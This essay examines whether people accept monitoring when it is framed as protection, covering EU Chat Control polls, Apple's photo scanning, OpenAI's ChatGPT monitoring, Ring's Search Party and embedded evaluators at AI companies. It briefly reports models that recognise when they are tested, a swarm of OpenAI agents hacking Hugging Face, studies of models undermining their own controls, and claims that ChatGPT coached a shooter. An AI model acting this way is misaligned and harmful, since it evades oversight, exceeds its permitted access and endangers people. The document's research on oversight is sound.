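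These questions did not mention that software has to scan everyone's messages to find the few abusive ones on a platform, or that it sometimes flags innocent ones. The question about the law also put pressure on respondents with a warning that detection, "voluntary or not", would become illegal if the EU did not agree on the law by August 2024. The EU later extended its temporary rules to April 2026 without passing the law.

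The questionnaire stated that the tools might interfere with privacy, and an early question asked whether "the ability to detect child abuse" or "the right to online privacy" mattered more. Sixty percent chose detection, 36% called the two equally important and 2% chose privacy. The Commission's summary adds the first two figures to report that 96% consider detection at least as important as privacy. Adding the last two gives 38% who consider privacy at least as important as detection.

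Other results suggest that many people were answering the simpler question of whether somebody should catch child abusers. Support for scanning was 87% for both private messages and public forums. Respondents supported tools of very different reliability almost equally. And 16% agreed that the exchange of abuse images "should be left undetected", though few of them can have meant it.

The law's best-known critic is Patrick Breyer, then a Pirate Party member of the European Parliament. In *Manipulative EU opinion poll no justification for indiscriminate chat control*, Breyer objects that the survey implied detection would be free of errors. Breyer also quotes Martin Höpner of the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Societies, who called the items "sunshine questions" that could only produce answers useful to the Commission. The objection about errors is sound, but Breyer overstates the case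 by saying that only one question concerned messages, since another asked about encrypted ones.

According to Breyer, up to 80% of the messages and photos that software reports turn out not to be criminal. That sounds like terrible software, but even accurate software can produce such a figure because abusive messages are rare. Suppose a service carries a billion messages a day and 250 of them contain abuse material. Software that finds all 250 and wrongly flags one innocent message in a million also reports about 1,000 innocent ones:

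1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 250) = 80%

A pollster could truthfully tell one group that four in five of the software's reports are wrong and another that it misjudges one innocent message in a million. The two groups would probably give very different answers about the same software.

### Polls from the law's opponents and supporters

Breyer had commissioned his own poll in 2021, while the EU was negotiating temporary rules that allowed companies to scan messages voluntarily. YouGov surveyed 10,265 people in ten EU countries, of whom 72% opposed scanning and 18% were in favour, according to Breyer's press release *Poll*. The release paraphrases the question, which concerned the "automatic searching of all personal electronic mail and messages of each citizen" for suspicious content. Respondents were also told about the risk of false reports, according to Breyer's later article. The paraphrase mentions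 the search for child abuse images, but not the children whom police might rescue or any human check before a report reaches the police.

The polls appear to conflict even within one age group. In Breyer's poll, 73% of people aged 18 to 24 rejected scanning, while in the Commission's poll, 78% of the same age group supported detection in messages.

ECPAT (2023), an international network against child sexual exploitation that backs the EU law, also surveyed about 25,000 adults in Britain and 15 EU countries. It found that 71% would give up some online privacy if this helped to protect children from abuse. ECPAT asked respondents to assume that the monitoring works, as YouGov later did when it asked Americans about giving up privacy for less crime.

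A British poll for the children's charity NSPCC asked about encryption rather than scanning. According to the College of Policing's *Support for end-to-end encryption increases* (2021), 33% of adults supported end-to-end encryption on social media and messaging services, rising to 62% if companies introduced it only once they could ensure children's safety. The condition changed the substance of the question as well as its wording, because it removed the conflict between privacy and child protection that makes the policy difficult.

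In early 2026 CEDMO, a Central European research centre on digital media, surveyed people in nine countries. Its *Chat Control 2.0* (2026) reports that six in ten thought the law would improve online safety, and about a fifth were willing to protest against it. Neither figure measures support for the law, since a person can expect it to work and still consider it too intrusive.

| Poll | What people judged | Result |
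|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2023 | Detection in messages on a platform with a significant risk | 87% in favour |
| European Commission, 2023 | The same in encrypted messages | 83% in favour |
| Breyer, 2021 | Automatic search of every citizen's messages | 18% in favour, 72% against |
| ECPAT, 2023 | Giving up some privacy if it helps protect children | 71% willing |
| NSPCC, 2021 | End-to-end encryption | 33% in favour |
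| NSPCC, 2021 | End-to-end encryption, with children's safety ensured | 62% in favour |
| CEDMO, 2026 | Whether the law would improve online safety | about 60% yes |

The 69-point gap between the Commission's 87% and Breyer's 18% is too large to attribute to a protective phrase. In Pew's 2013 experiment, support differed by only 25 points between the best- and worst-received descriptions. The two European polls described different systems, one limited to risky platforms and the other covering everyone. They were also conducted two years apart, covered different countries and used different lead-in questions. A fair test would show everyone the same proposal and tell random groups about the rescued children, the false reports, both or neither.

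### Where the EU law stands

EU governments agreed on a new negotiating position in November 2025. According to a report quoted in *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate* (Tsai, 2025), the new text no longer required companies to scan all private messages. Opponents argued that it would still push companies to scan "voluntarily" by rewarding those that did and penalising those that did not.

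Meanwhile, the temporary permission lapsed on 3 April 2026, after Parliament rejected an extension in March. Rhein-Zeitung's *EU einig bei «Chatkontrolle»* (2026) reported that the EU restored it in July for an interim period. According to Luxatia International, 314 members of Parliament voted to reject the interim rules, more than voted to keep them. The rules still passed because rejection at that stage required an absolute majority of all 720 members, or 361 votes. They allow voluntary scanning of unencrypted content until 3 April 2028.

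Negotiators on the permanent law have provisionally excluded encrypted content, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), although 83% of the Commission's respondents supported scanning it. They still disagree about whether companies may look for new images and grooming as well as known images. Parliament also wants monitoring to target particular users and require a judge's approval, but the Commission and the governments do not, as Rudl (2026) explains in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*. Nearly 600 cybersecurity and privacy researchers signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, and Breyer (2026) publicised the letter in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*. The talks are due to finish on 8 December 2026, but Reuter (2026) reported on 2 December in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt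 vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that important points remained open.

### Apple's plan to scan photos on phones

In August 2021 Apple had announced a narrower form of scanning, in which iPhones would check photos for known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. The phone would compute a hash of each photo, compare it with a list from child-safety organisations, and attach the result to the photo in encrypted form. Apple could read the results only after about 30 matches on one account. An employee would then look at the matching images and, if they showed abuse, close the account and report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

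The protective case was strong because the harm was serious, the software looked only for listed images, and the threshold of 30 made false reports unlikely. Security researchers and civil liberties groups objected mainly to what Apple could do next. The software matched hashes without identifying what the images showed, so a government could demand that Apple add other pictures, such as protest posters, to the list. Apple promised to refuse such demands, but people who distrusted governments had little reason to rely on that promise.

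Apple postponed the plan within a month and abandoned it in December 2022. When it explained the decision in writing to a child-safety group in 2023, it repeated its critics' argument that scanning for one kind of content could open the way to bulk surveillance.

Apple kept a different feature, Communication Safety, which warns children when they receive or are about to send nude pictures but does not report anyone. Apple had first planned to alert the parents of younger children, but removed this before release. Tsai quotes a reader who explains that the warnings protect children from nude images, while Chat Control is meant to catch adults who share abuse images.

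The main problem with Apple's plan was that it put the scan on a device people own and carry everywhere. Accuracy mattered less, and so did scanning as such, since Google and Microsoft were already searching Gmail and Outlook.com messages on their own servers. Customers may expect a storage company to inspect what it stores, but not expect their own phones to be used to inspect them.

### How OpenAI monitors ChatGPT conversations

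AI companies scan conversations for a wider range of harms, and a conversation about violence is harder to judge than a match with a known image. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company monitors ChatGPT. The company first uses automated systems, including classifiers, hash matching, lists of blocked terms and AI models that reason about a conversation.

When these systems flag an account or conversation, a trained employee reviews it along with the surrounding messages and the user's earlier behaviour. OpenAI says these reviewers have limited access to users' information and must follow confidentiality rules. They can dismiss the case, find that the user broke the rules, or pass it on for closer investigation. For serious violations, OpenAI closes all of the user's accounts and tries to stop the user from opening new ones. Users can appeal.

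Investigators then assess a small number of cases in more depth. If a conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police. Its criteria are flexible, because someone planning an attack may not tell a chatbot the target, method and time. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may also alert the parent to signs of acute distress, without showing them the conversation.

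OpenAI presents this monitoring as protection for communities, and much of it plausibly is. But its post gives no figures for how many conversations its systems flag, how many its employees read, or how many reach the police, so users can't judge how likely a stranger is to read theirs.

An earlier version of the policy had already angered users. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it "may refer" a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Futurism described the anger and listed practical objections, including that OpenAI might get a user's location wrong and that a prankster could pose as somebody else and type threats to get armed police sent to that person's home. These users had learned that a service many of them had used as if it were private also had a control purpose, police reporting.

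### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Six months later OpenAI faced the opposite complaint. In February 2026 a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had flagged the shooter's conversations about violence and closed the account in June 2025. Employees considered telling the police but decided the conversations did not meet the company's threshold of an imminent and credible risk. After the attack OpenAI loosened its criteria and told the Canadian government that under the new criteria it would have reported the account.

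British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, alleging that the company had failed to warn the police, according to *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026). *B.C. Government Considering Legal Action Against OpenAI Following Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Strickland, 2026) had reported in July that the province planned to sue. The province's attorney general also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable, according to *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

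By then, media reports had raised a second accusation, that ChatGPT had coached the shooter. Prime Minister Mark Carney responded that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn. Karadeglija (2026) wrote in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* that it was unclear whether he meant a digital safety bill the government had already proposed or a new law. The two accusations call for different remedies. A duty to report would make companies watch users more closely, while a chatbot that gives dangerous advice needs better training. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has also ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about the shooting, and the company is contesting the order, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), also by The Canadian Press.

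Polls on mandatory reporting are hard to find. Global News' *Canadian governments should regulate AI, 85% of Canadians say* reports broad support for regulation, but that 85% could include both people who want companies to report more chats and people who want them to read fewer.

A useful poll would have to tell respondents about the people a looser rule reports by mistake. Suppose OpenAI's reviewers see 10,000 accounts a year that discuss violence, and ten of those users will later attack someone. A strict rule might refer 100 accounts to the police, including three of the ten. A looser rule might refer 2,000, including eight. The looser rule would give the police a chance to stop five more attacks, but it would also report about 1,900 more people who would have hurt nobody. After a shooting, everyone knows about the attacker the strict rule missed, but nobody can name the people the looser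 rule would have reported by mistake, so a debate that begins with an attack tends to favour more reporting.

The users who were furious in 2025 and the officials who sued in 2026 were different people, and the officials represent a place where people had died. Their different reactions therefore don't show that the public changed its mind.

### Ring's lost dog

Amazon's doorbell-camera company, Ring, promoted a much gentler purpose in a 30-second Super Bowl advertisement in February 2026, which showed a family looking for their lost dog. Given a photo of the animal, Ring's Search Party feature uses AI to look for it in video from participating outdoor cameras nearby. According to Quartz, the feature sends a possible match to the camera's owner, who decides what to do. Quartz also wrote that viewers saw the advertisement as selling either "comfort, or control".

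Many people saw the technology as a means of control. Reason's *Photo* (2026) quotes the American Civil Liberties Union's warning that it "may be applied to puppies today, but where else could it go?" Days later, Ring cancelled a planned partnership with Flock Safety, which supplies number-plate cameras to police. The partnership would have let Ring owners share video with the police through Flock, according to CBS News in *Amazon ends Flock partnership after backlash over Super Bowl ad*.

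The link between the advertisement and the cancellation is looser than the headlines suggested. The Associated Press reported in *Amazon’s Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026) that Search Party had nothing to do with Flock and that Ring's announcement did not mention the advertisement. Fortune (2026) reported that several cities then suspended or ended their contracts with Flock, and attributed this to growing public hostility. But Flock was already facing criticism over misuse by police and over who could search its records, so the cities may have had other reasons.

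The advertisement probably backfired partly because it showed that AI could search a whole neighbourhood's doorbell cameras at once. Viewers who had thought of a Ring camera as a way to see who was at the door learned that it could be part of a network. The benefit was also small. Nearly nine in ten Americans accept licence-plate readers as a way to find missing children, but finding a lost dog is a weak reason to build a system that could just as easily look for a person.

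### Which protective claims held

A credible harm was not enough to win acceptance for scanning. Nobody doubted that people trade child abuse images, yet Apple gave up its plan and EU negotiators have so far exempted encrypted messages. Ring cited the weakest harm and met immediate ridicule. In OpenAI's case, the attack in Tumbler Ridge made the danger concrete, and officials began to demand more reporting.

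A narrow target helped less than the survey experiments would suggest, perhaps because the systems still had to examine everyone's photos or video to find it. Apple looked only for listed images, and Ring for one dog. Scanning of unencrypted messages for known images has lasted longest in Europe, with a gap of a few months in 2026. Its target is precise, but it also had the advantage of starting before most people had heard of it.

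Public opposition seems to have come mostly from how easily people could imagine a second use for the technology. People need no technical knowledge to see that a list of forbidden pictures could grow, or that cameras that recognise a dog could recognise a neighbour. A critic can predict this function creep in one sentence, and the company can't disprove it in advance, only make a promise about its future conduct. The objection has less force against ChatGPT monitoring, because reporting threats to the police is the declared purpose, and people argue about where to set the threshold.

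These comparisons rest on a few controversies that became known because somebody objected. A scanner that people accepted without complaint would not have made the news, so the cases probably overstate how often protective claims fail. The systems also differed in who ran them, what they searched and when, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of how their owners described them. Amazon could have tested that effect more easily than any outside researcher by showing the lost-dog advertisement in some cities and a plain description of Search Party in others before it paid for a Super Bowl spot.

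## Public support for monitoring AI companies

Independent checks on AI companies are probably so popular partly because people think of them as applying to somebody else's business. Drivers who approve of number-plate cameras, by contrast, accept that their own cars will be photographed. In the Canadian pandemic experiment, too, people became more favourable to a tracing app after reading about others who broke the rules. But some oversight of AI companies also collects information about the people who use their products, and pollsters rarely mention this.

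### Companies, chips and customers

Inspectors who oversee an AI developer test its models, read its internal records and interview its staff to find out whether the models are dangerous and whether the company keeps its safety promises. They observe employees only in their work.

A regulator can also oversee computing power. Training the most capable models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, so few companies can do it. Mintz (2026), an American law firm, notes that laws in California, New York and Illinois use computing-power thresholds to decide which models they cover. California's threshold is 10²⁶ calculations. A good home graphics card does roughly 10¹⁴ a second, so to reach the threshold it would need

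10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹² seconds

or about 32,000 years. A threshold that high affects large companies and leaves hobbyists alone.

Oversight of customers and users differs from oversight of AI companies because the people being watched are ordinary citizens. Companies scan what users type, check who they are and sometimes report them to the police, as OpenAI does with a few ChatGPT conversations. An inspected company gives up some secrecy and staff time, but its lawyers can negotiate the terms. A user whose conversation is flagged may have told the chatbot about an illness or a violent fantasy, and never meets the reviewer who reads it.

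A rule written for companies can also affect their users. An auditor checking whether a company stops people who seek help with biological weapons has to look at requests the company caught and at some that it let through. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive the people in charge of them, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its models. One example is whether the company's monitors cover every use of a model. Checking coverage is sensible, but a company graded on it can improve its grade by scanning more conversations. Making developers liable for harm also gives them an incentive to scan more.

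Rules about chips can reach individuals too, since many developers rent computing power from cloud companies. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who might be training powerful models. A legislature could also extend a rule from a handful of companies to hobbyists by lowering its threshold. The home graphics card would cross a threshold of 10²⁰ calculations in 12 days.

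The public's fears make this spread more likely. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. Inspecting a developer's models addresses the concern about AI agents fairly directly, but a company can do little about people using AI to cause harm without paying some attention to what its users do.

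### Inspectors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outsiders usually tested an AI model shortly before its release. Apollo Research gives three reasons why this is too late. A model can cause harm while only the company's own staff are using it. The danger also depends on the company's controls, which a test of the finished model does not examine. Some models recognise when they are being tested, which makes the results hard to trust. Apollo cites an incident in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Apollo argues that the problem arose during development, well before any release test.

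METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tried out deeper access with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to go further and give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six employees have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

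METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, shows what this means in practice. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose when Anthropic removed something and whether METR's findings depended on it.

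Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised employee-level access. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, and the AI research organisations Goodfire and Transluce. Each has a limited task. Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, according to the organisation's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

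NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the programme much more restrictive than Altman's promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, but welcomed the pilot because it was voluntary.

In all these arrangements, people do the inspecting with some help from AI. Transluce's tool Docent uses AI models to help people analyse records of what AI agents have done. OpenAI's outside assessors also examine the software the company uses to monitor its models, and Apollo will check whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning about undermining its controls. The records may also contain a good deal about people, because the company's employees give the models tasks and write to them all day.

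### Voluntary promises and proposed laws

Anthropic and OpenAI are not obliged to keep their evaluators, and the White House accord that technology executives reached with President Trump on 29 September is also voluntary. According to Claims Journal, the accord took the place of new federal rules, and the companies agreed to outside safety assessments and stricter internal controls. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose auditors before anybody knows what the auditors will measure.

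Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes an executive order that asks developers to voluntarily submit advanced models to the government up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". Treasury, defence and security officials are to assess the models with classified tests.

Congress has not passed a binding law. Transformer (2026), an AI policy publication, compared three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in force. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers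 liable for their models' unintended actions against other people.

Two of these names resemble the alternatives in a framing experiment. "MONITOR" emphasizes watching and "SAFE" emphasizes protection, but the SAFE AI Act is the one that would place government staff in the companies' offices.

### What the 2026 polls asked

In the Quinnipiac poll of 1,202 adults, conducted from 24 to 27 September, 86% supported requiring AI companies "to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. The wording is fair in that it mentions a downside, but it doesn't specify who would check the companies or what the checkers could read. Supporters could have had in mind anything from a crash test to inspectors reading the company's email. People can also want safety standards without having thought about how anyone would monitor whether companies meet them.

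The Program for Public Consultation's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to separating the two. The University of Maryland programme surveyed 2,509 Americans from online panels in February and asked about 2,000 of them each AI question. The questions covered AI that makes decisions with large effects on people, such as those on loans or hiring. Of those asked, 78% supported requiring new programs to pass a government-designed test before use, and 74% supported allowing the government to audit programs already in use. In Iowa, where it surveyed 2,000 people from May to June, the figures were 80% and 70%.

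The national gap is barely larger than the survey's margin of error, but the gap in Iowa is too large to be chance. People may be a little warier of inspection than of tests, but the questions also differed in that one concerned new products and the other concerned products people already use. Both followed a protective introduction that described the aim as making the programs follow regulations, protect data and avoid unintended biases.

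Another question used the word "monitor", and 80% favoured its proposal for a federal agency that would monitor new AI programs, define best practices, advise on policy and enforce regulations. The result does not show which of these roles people supported.

Polls about the most powerful systems find similarly high support. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,690 adults. The AI Policy Institute, which argues for stronger regulation, polled 1,007 likely voters the same month for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

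| Poll | What people judged | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight | Independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment | 89% |
| Verasight | Public disclosure of safety test results | 89% |
| Quinnipiac | Independent safety standards, even if development slows | 86% |
| Verasight | Federal power to block a system that poses a risk | 80% |
| Program for Public Consultation | Government-designed test for new decision-making AI | 78% |
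| Program for Public Consultation | Government audits of decision-making AI already in use | 74% |
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% |
| AI Policy Institute | Required government review, against voluntary review | 65% |
| AI Policy Institute | Federal national-security testing | 59% |

Support appears to fall as the government's role grows, but the table isn't enough to confirm this because the polls used different methods. Verasight's respondents could only support or oppose a measure, while the AI Policy Institute's could also say they were unsure. On national-security testing, 18% were unsure and 23% were opposed. The institute's sample also came from an online panel that people had volunteered for. Even so, no version of the question produced a majority against oversight.

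The same poll weakly suggests that security wording divides the parties on AI. In it, 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported national-security testing, while 61% of Republicans and 67% of Democrats supported government-led safety standards. The sample included about 340 Republicans, so the first gap is about as large as chance could produce, and the second could easily be due to chance. Pew's anti-terrorism phrase had about the same effect on both parties in 2013.

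Other widely quoted figures don't measure support for oversight. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of 2,140 adults said in late September that AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, but people who think so might want inspectors, a ban or simply fewer chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* had found almost the same share, 63%, in February. This doesn't show that the year's security incidents left opinion unchanged, because far more people were undecided in Pew's poll, where 16% chose "not sure". In AP-NORC's poll, 27% chose "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), which leaves almost nobody undecided. Among people with an opinion, the share who thought AI was moving too fast was therefore about 75% in Pew's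 poll and 65% in AP-NORC's. That share may have fallen, or undecided people may simply choose "about right" when they have to pick an answer.

Americans are much less sure who should do the checking. When the government and a company disagree about safety, 49% of Verasight's respondents would give the government the final say, 16% would give it to the company, and 35% were not sure. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. AP-NORC found that 31% approved of how Trump was dealing with AI, and that 39% trusted neither party to handle it well.

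### A conjoint experiment in seven countries

Polls cover one proposal at a time, so they can't show which part of it people like. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents compared pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, left authority with the government or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. Respondents judged the proposals for AI in the workplace, policing and war, after reading a balanced account of the benefits and risks in each area.

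Proposals aimed at safety were 12 percentage points more likely to win than those aimed at innovation. The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were each about a quarter as large.

The 12 points understate how people chose when they had a real choice between the two aims. If chance set each proposal's aim separately, both proposals in a pair had the same aim half the time, and the aim could not decide between them. Let *p* be the probability that people choose the safety proposal when the aims differ. The gap is then

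*p* − 0.5 = 0.12

so *p* is 62%, and the innovation proposal won the other 38%. By the same reasoning, a proposal that gave authority to the government beat one that gave it to firms by only about 53 to 47.

People in every country preferred safety, though in China the preference was small enough to be due to chance. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government, while Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Taken together, people in the seven countries had no clear preference in the workplace.

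This is the best available evidence on how much a protective purpose adds to support for an AI proposal, because the two proposals were otherwise equal on average. It is more limited as evidence about monitoring companies. The safety proposal was compared with one that promoted innovation, not one without a stated purpose. Few people would vote against "safety", and the proposals did not describe any inspection. People may also have assumed that a safety proposal contained stricter checks.

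Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the major powers' policies differ from what the public prefers, most of all in the United States. That holds for the three broad choices they tested, but even the less popular options scored above the midpoint when people rated proposals one at a time, so an American who prefers public oversight may still be content with voluntary audits.

### Experiments on how AI risks are described

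No published experiment seems to have described the same plan for overseeing AI laboratories to some people as protection and to others as control. The closest experiments vary how people hear about the dangers of AI, then measure their views on what should be done about them.

The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, ran three survey experiments with 7,867 adults between July 2022 and March 2023 (*Framing the Social Implications of AI*, 2026). Randomly chosen groups spent at least 30 seconds reading a short text about AI and bias, such as one about how AI can amplify bias in society. A control group read nothing. Everyone then answered questions about AI and about policies to prevent it from causing harm.

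The control group read nothing, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the facts. The institute also tested many texts on many outcomes and considered results at the 10% significance level, which chance alone would produce in one comparison out of ten. The texts described unfair decisions by AI, which might lead readers to want audits of hiring software without giving them any view on inspectors at Anthropic.

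Political scientists designed another experiment about AI surveillance by governments, which is closer to the subject of monitoring. Seven groups each read a different paragraph and an eighth read none. One paragraph was about how AI surveillance could make cities and borders safer, and another was about how emergency uses often become routine. The others covered human rights, errors and discrimination, the monitoring of protesters, Chinese suppliers, and the risk that regulation stifles innovation. The researchers then asked participants about their support for regulating the technology and their willingness to take political action. They planned a pilot with students and then national surveys in the United States and the United Kingdom.

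Here a protective frame should lower support for regulation, because the regulation would restrict the surveillance. But the safety paragraph also mentions that 51% of advanced democracies use AI surveillance, compared with 37% of closed autocracies, so readers might be reassured by which governments use it rather than by the promise of safety. With eight groups, even a sample of 2,000 would leave too few people in each to detect most framing effects.

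An experiment on monitoring AI companies would need only a protective, a control-focused and a neutral description of the same plan. The protective text could describe outside experts working inside AI companies to prevent dangerous accidents, while the control-focused text could describe the same experts watching what the companies do and reporting on them. The result is hard to predict because "control" may not put people off when it applies to a company they distrust. About eight in ten of AP-NORC's respondents wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, and 86% in the AI Policy Institute's poll wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Such high support leaves little room for a protective text to raise it. With a baseline near 86%, detecting a change of 3 points would take about 2,100 people per group.

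Survey evidence suggests that who proposes the oversight could matter more than how they describe it. When Verasight asked about the rules that AI companies have proposed for their own industry, 43% of respondents thought the proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public. A company that describes its own auditors as protection may meet more suspicion than a university that uses the same words. This fits the German experiment in which naming a disliked party lowered support for monitoring.

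### Objections to monitoring AI companies

Companies may gain too much influence over the people who check them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only the authority that Anthropic lets it keep. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had dated or lived with the people under audit would normally have to withdraw.

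Anthropic replies that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. These rules address financial ties better than friendships, and neither company's rules can stop it from withdrawing its invitation to evaluators. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is weakest on this point, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. A law that gave inspectors a right of entry would answer the objection, and the SAFE AI Act comes closest to such a law.

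People may have the opposite worry about government inspectors, that officials could use their power over AI companies for their own ends. They might hold up a model to punish a company that criticised them, or favour one whose products they want. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the June executive order lets the same authorities set the standards and verify them, with no outside check on mistakes. It also notes that there are no established criteria for becoming a trusted partner. It proposes that independent research centres assess the standards. Splitting the work this way makes abuse harder but decisions slower.

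Trade secrets limit what AI companies can disclose. Anthropic explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. One solution is to let evaluators see everything and publish only their conclusions. But readers of METR's November report got the conclusions without most of the evidence behind them. The evaluators' right to disclose that something is missing helps, and Apollo Research calls a similar right essential to its work at OpenAI. A reader who learns that a company removed important evidence knows to be careful, but still can't check the conclusion. This falls short of the public disclosure of test results that 89% of Verasight's respondents wanted.

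Staff privacy gets less attention. An evaluator with employee-like access can read messages from people who never agreed to let an outsider read them. Employees who know this may stop writing down their doubts, which would make the records look better but the company harder to inspect. The practice is not unusual, since bank examiners and factory inspectors also read work records. Still, a good arrangement would limit evaluators to records that bear on safety, keep names out of reports and protect employees who speak to them in confidence. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 68% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans supported legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies.

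The most far-reaching objection to monitoring AI companies is that it may expose their users. Someone who supports independent safety standards has not agreed to let an auditor read her conversations, and the standards may require a company to scan more of them. Some writers argue for monitoring everyone to prevent a catastrophe, but even a modest audit rule can unintentionally increase the monitoring of users. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by writing separate rules for companies and for users. Auditors could test safeguards with invented requests, receive counts of flagged conversations instead of the text, and see real conversations only with the names removed. These limits would make audits less thorough, since invented requests may not resemble what dangerous people type.

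A pollster could test how much support depends on people's own conversations being exempt by adding a sentence to Quinnipiac's question for a random half of respondents, explaining that auditors would read a sample of customers' conversations. If support in that group stayed near 86%, people would be accepting oversight of themselves as well as the companies. If it fell to the level of Americans' support for police use of number-plate cameras, much of the support for checking AI companies would depend on that exemption.

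## Whether acceptance under a protective frame is consent

A police department or company with a favourable poll has a ready answer to its critics, which is that the public agreed. Written out, the answer is a short argument:

1. Most people accept the monitoring when they hear it described as protection.
2. If most people accept something, the public has authorised it.
3. Therefore the public has authorised the monitoring.

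The first premise is true of only some systems. Nearly nine in ten Americans accept the use of plate readers to find missing children, but no description in Pew's 2013 experiment won majority support, even when it mentioned terrorism. Even where the premise is true, the argument has a gap, because people accepted monitoring as somebody described it, while the conclusion is about the system that is running.

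According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, people consent to an act "under a certain description". Its example is a man who lets a physician touch his testicles as part of a cancer exam but has not agreed to the same touch for any other reason. Likewise, a resident who approves of cameras as a way to find kidnapped children has not agreed to their use for any other purpose.

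### Four conditions

In medicine, consent has to be informed, voluntary and given by somebody capable of deciding. EU data protection law similarly defines consent as "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", as quoted in *Chapter 8* of a JD Supra legal guide. For monitoring, these standards require four conditions: people know how the monitoring will be used, they have a real alternative, the scope stays fixed, and they can withdraw.

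*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that consent requires a person to understand what she is authorising, as well as to be competent and free to choose. Polls rarely check for this understanding. She needs to know not only the official purpose but also who can search the records and what else the law lets them do. Singapore's residents knew the stated purpose of TraceTogether, but most presumably didn't know that the police could already demand its data.

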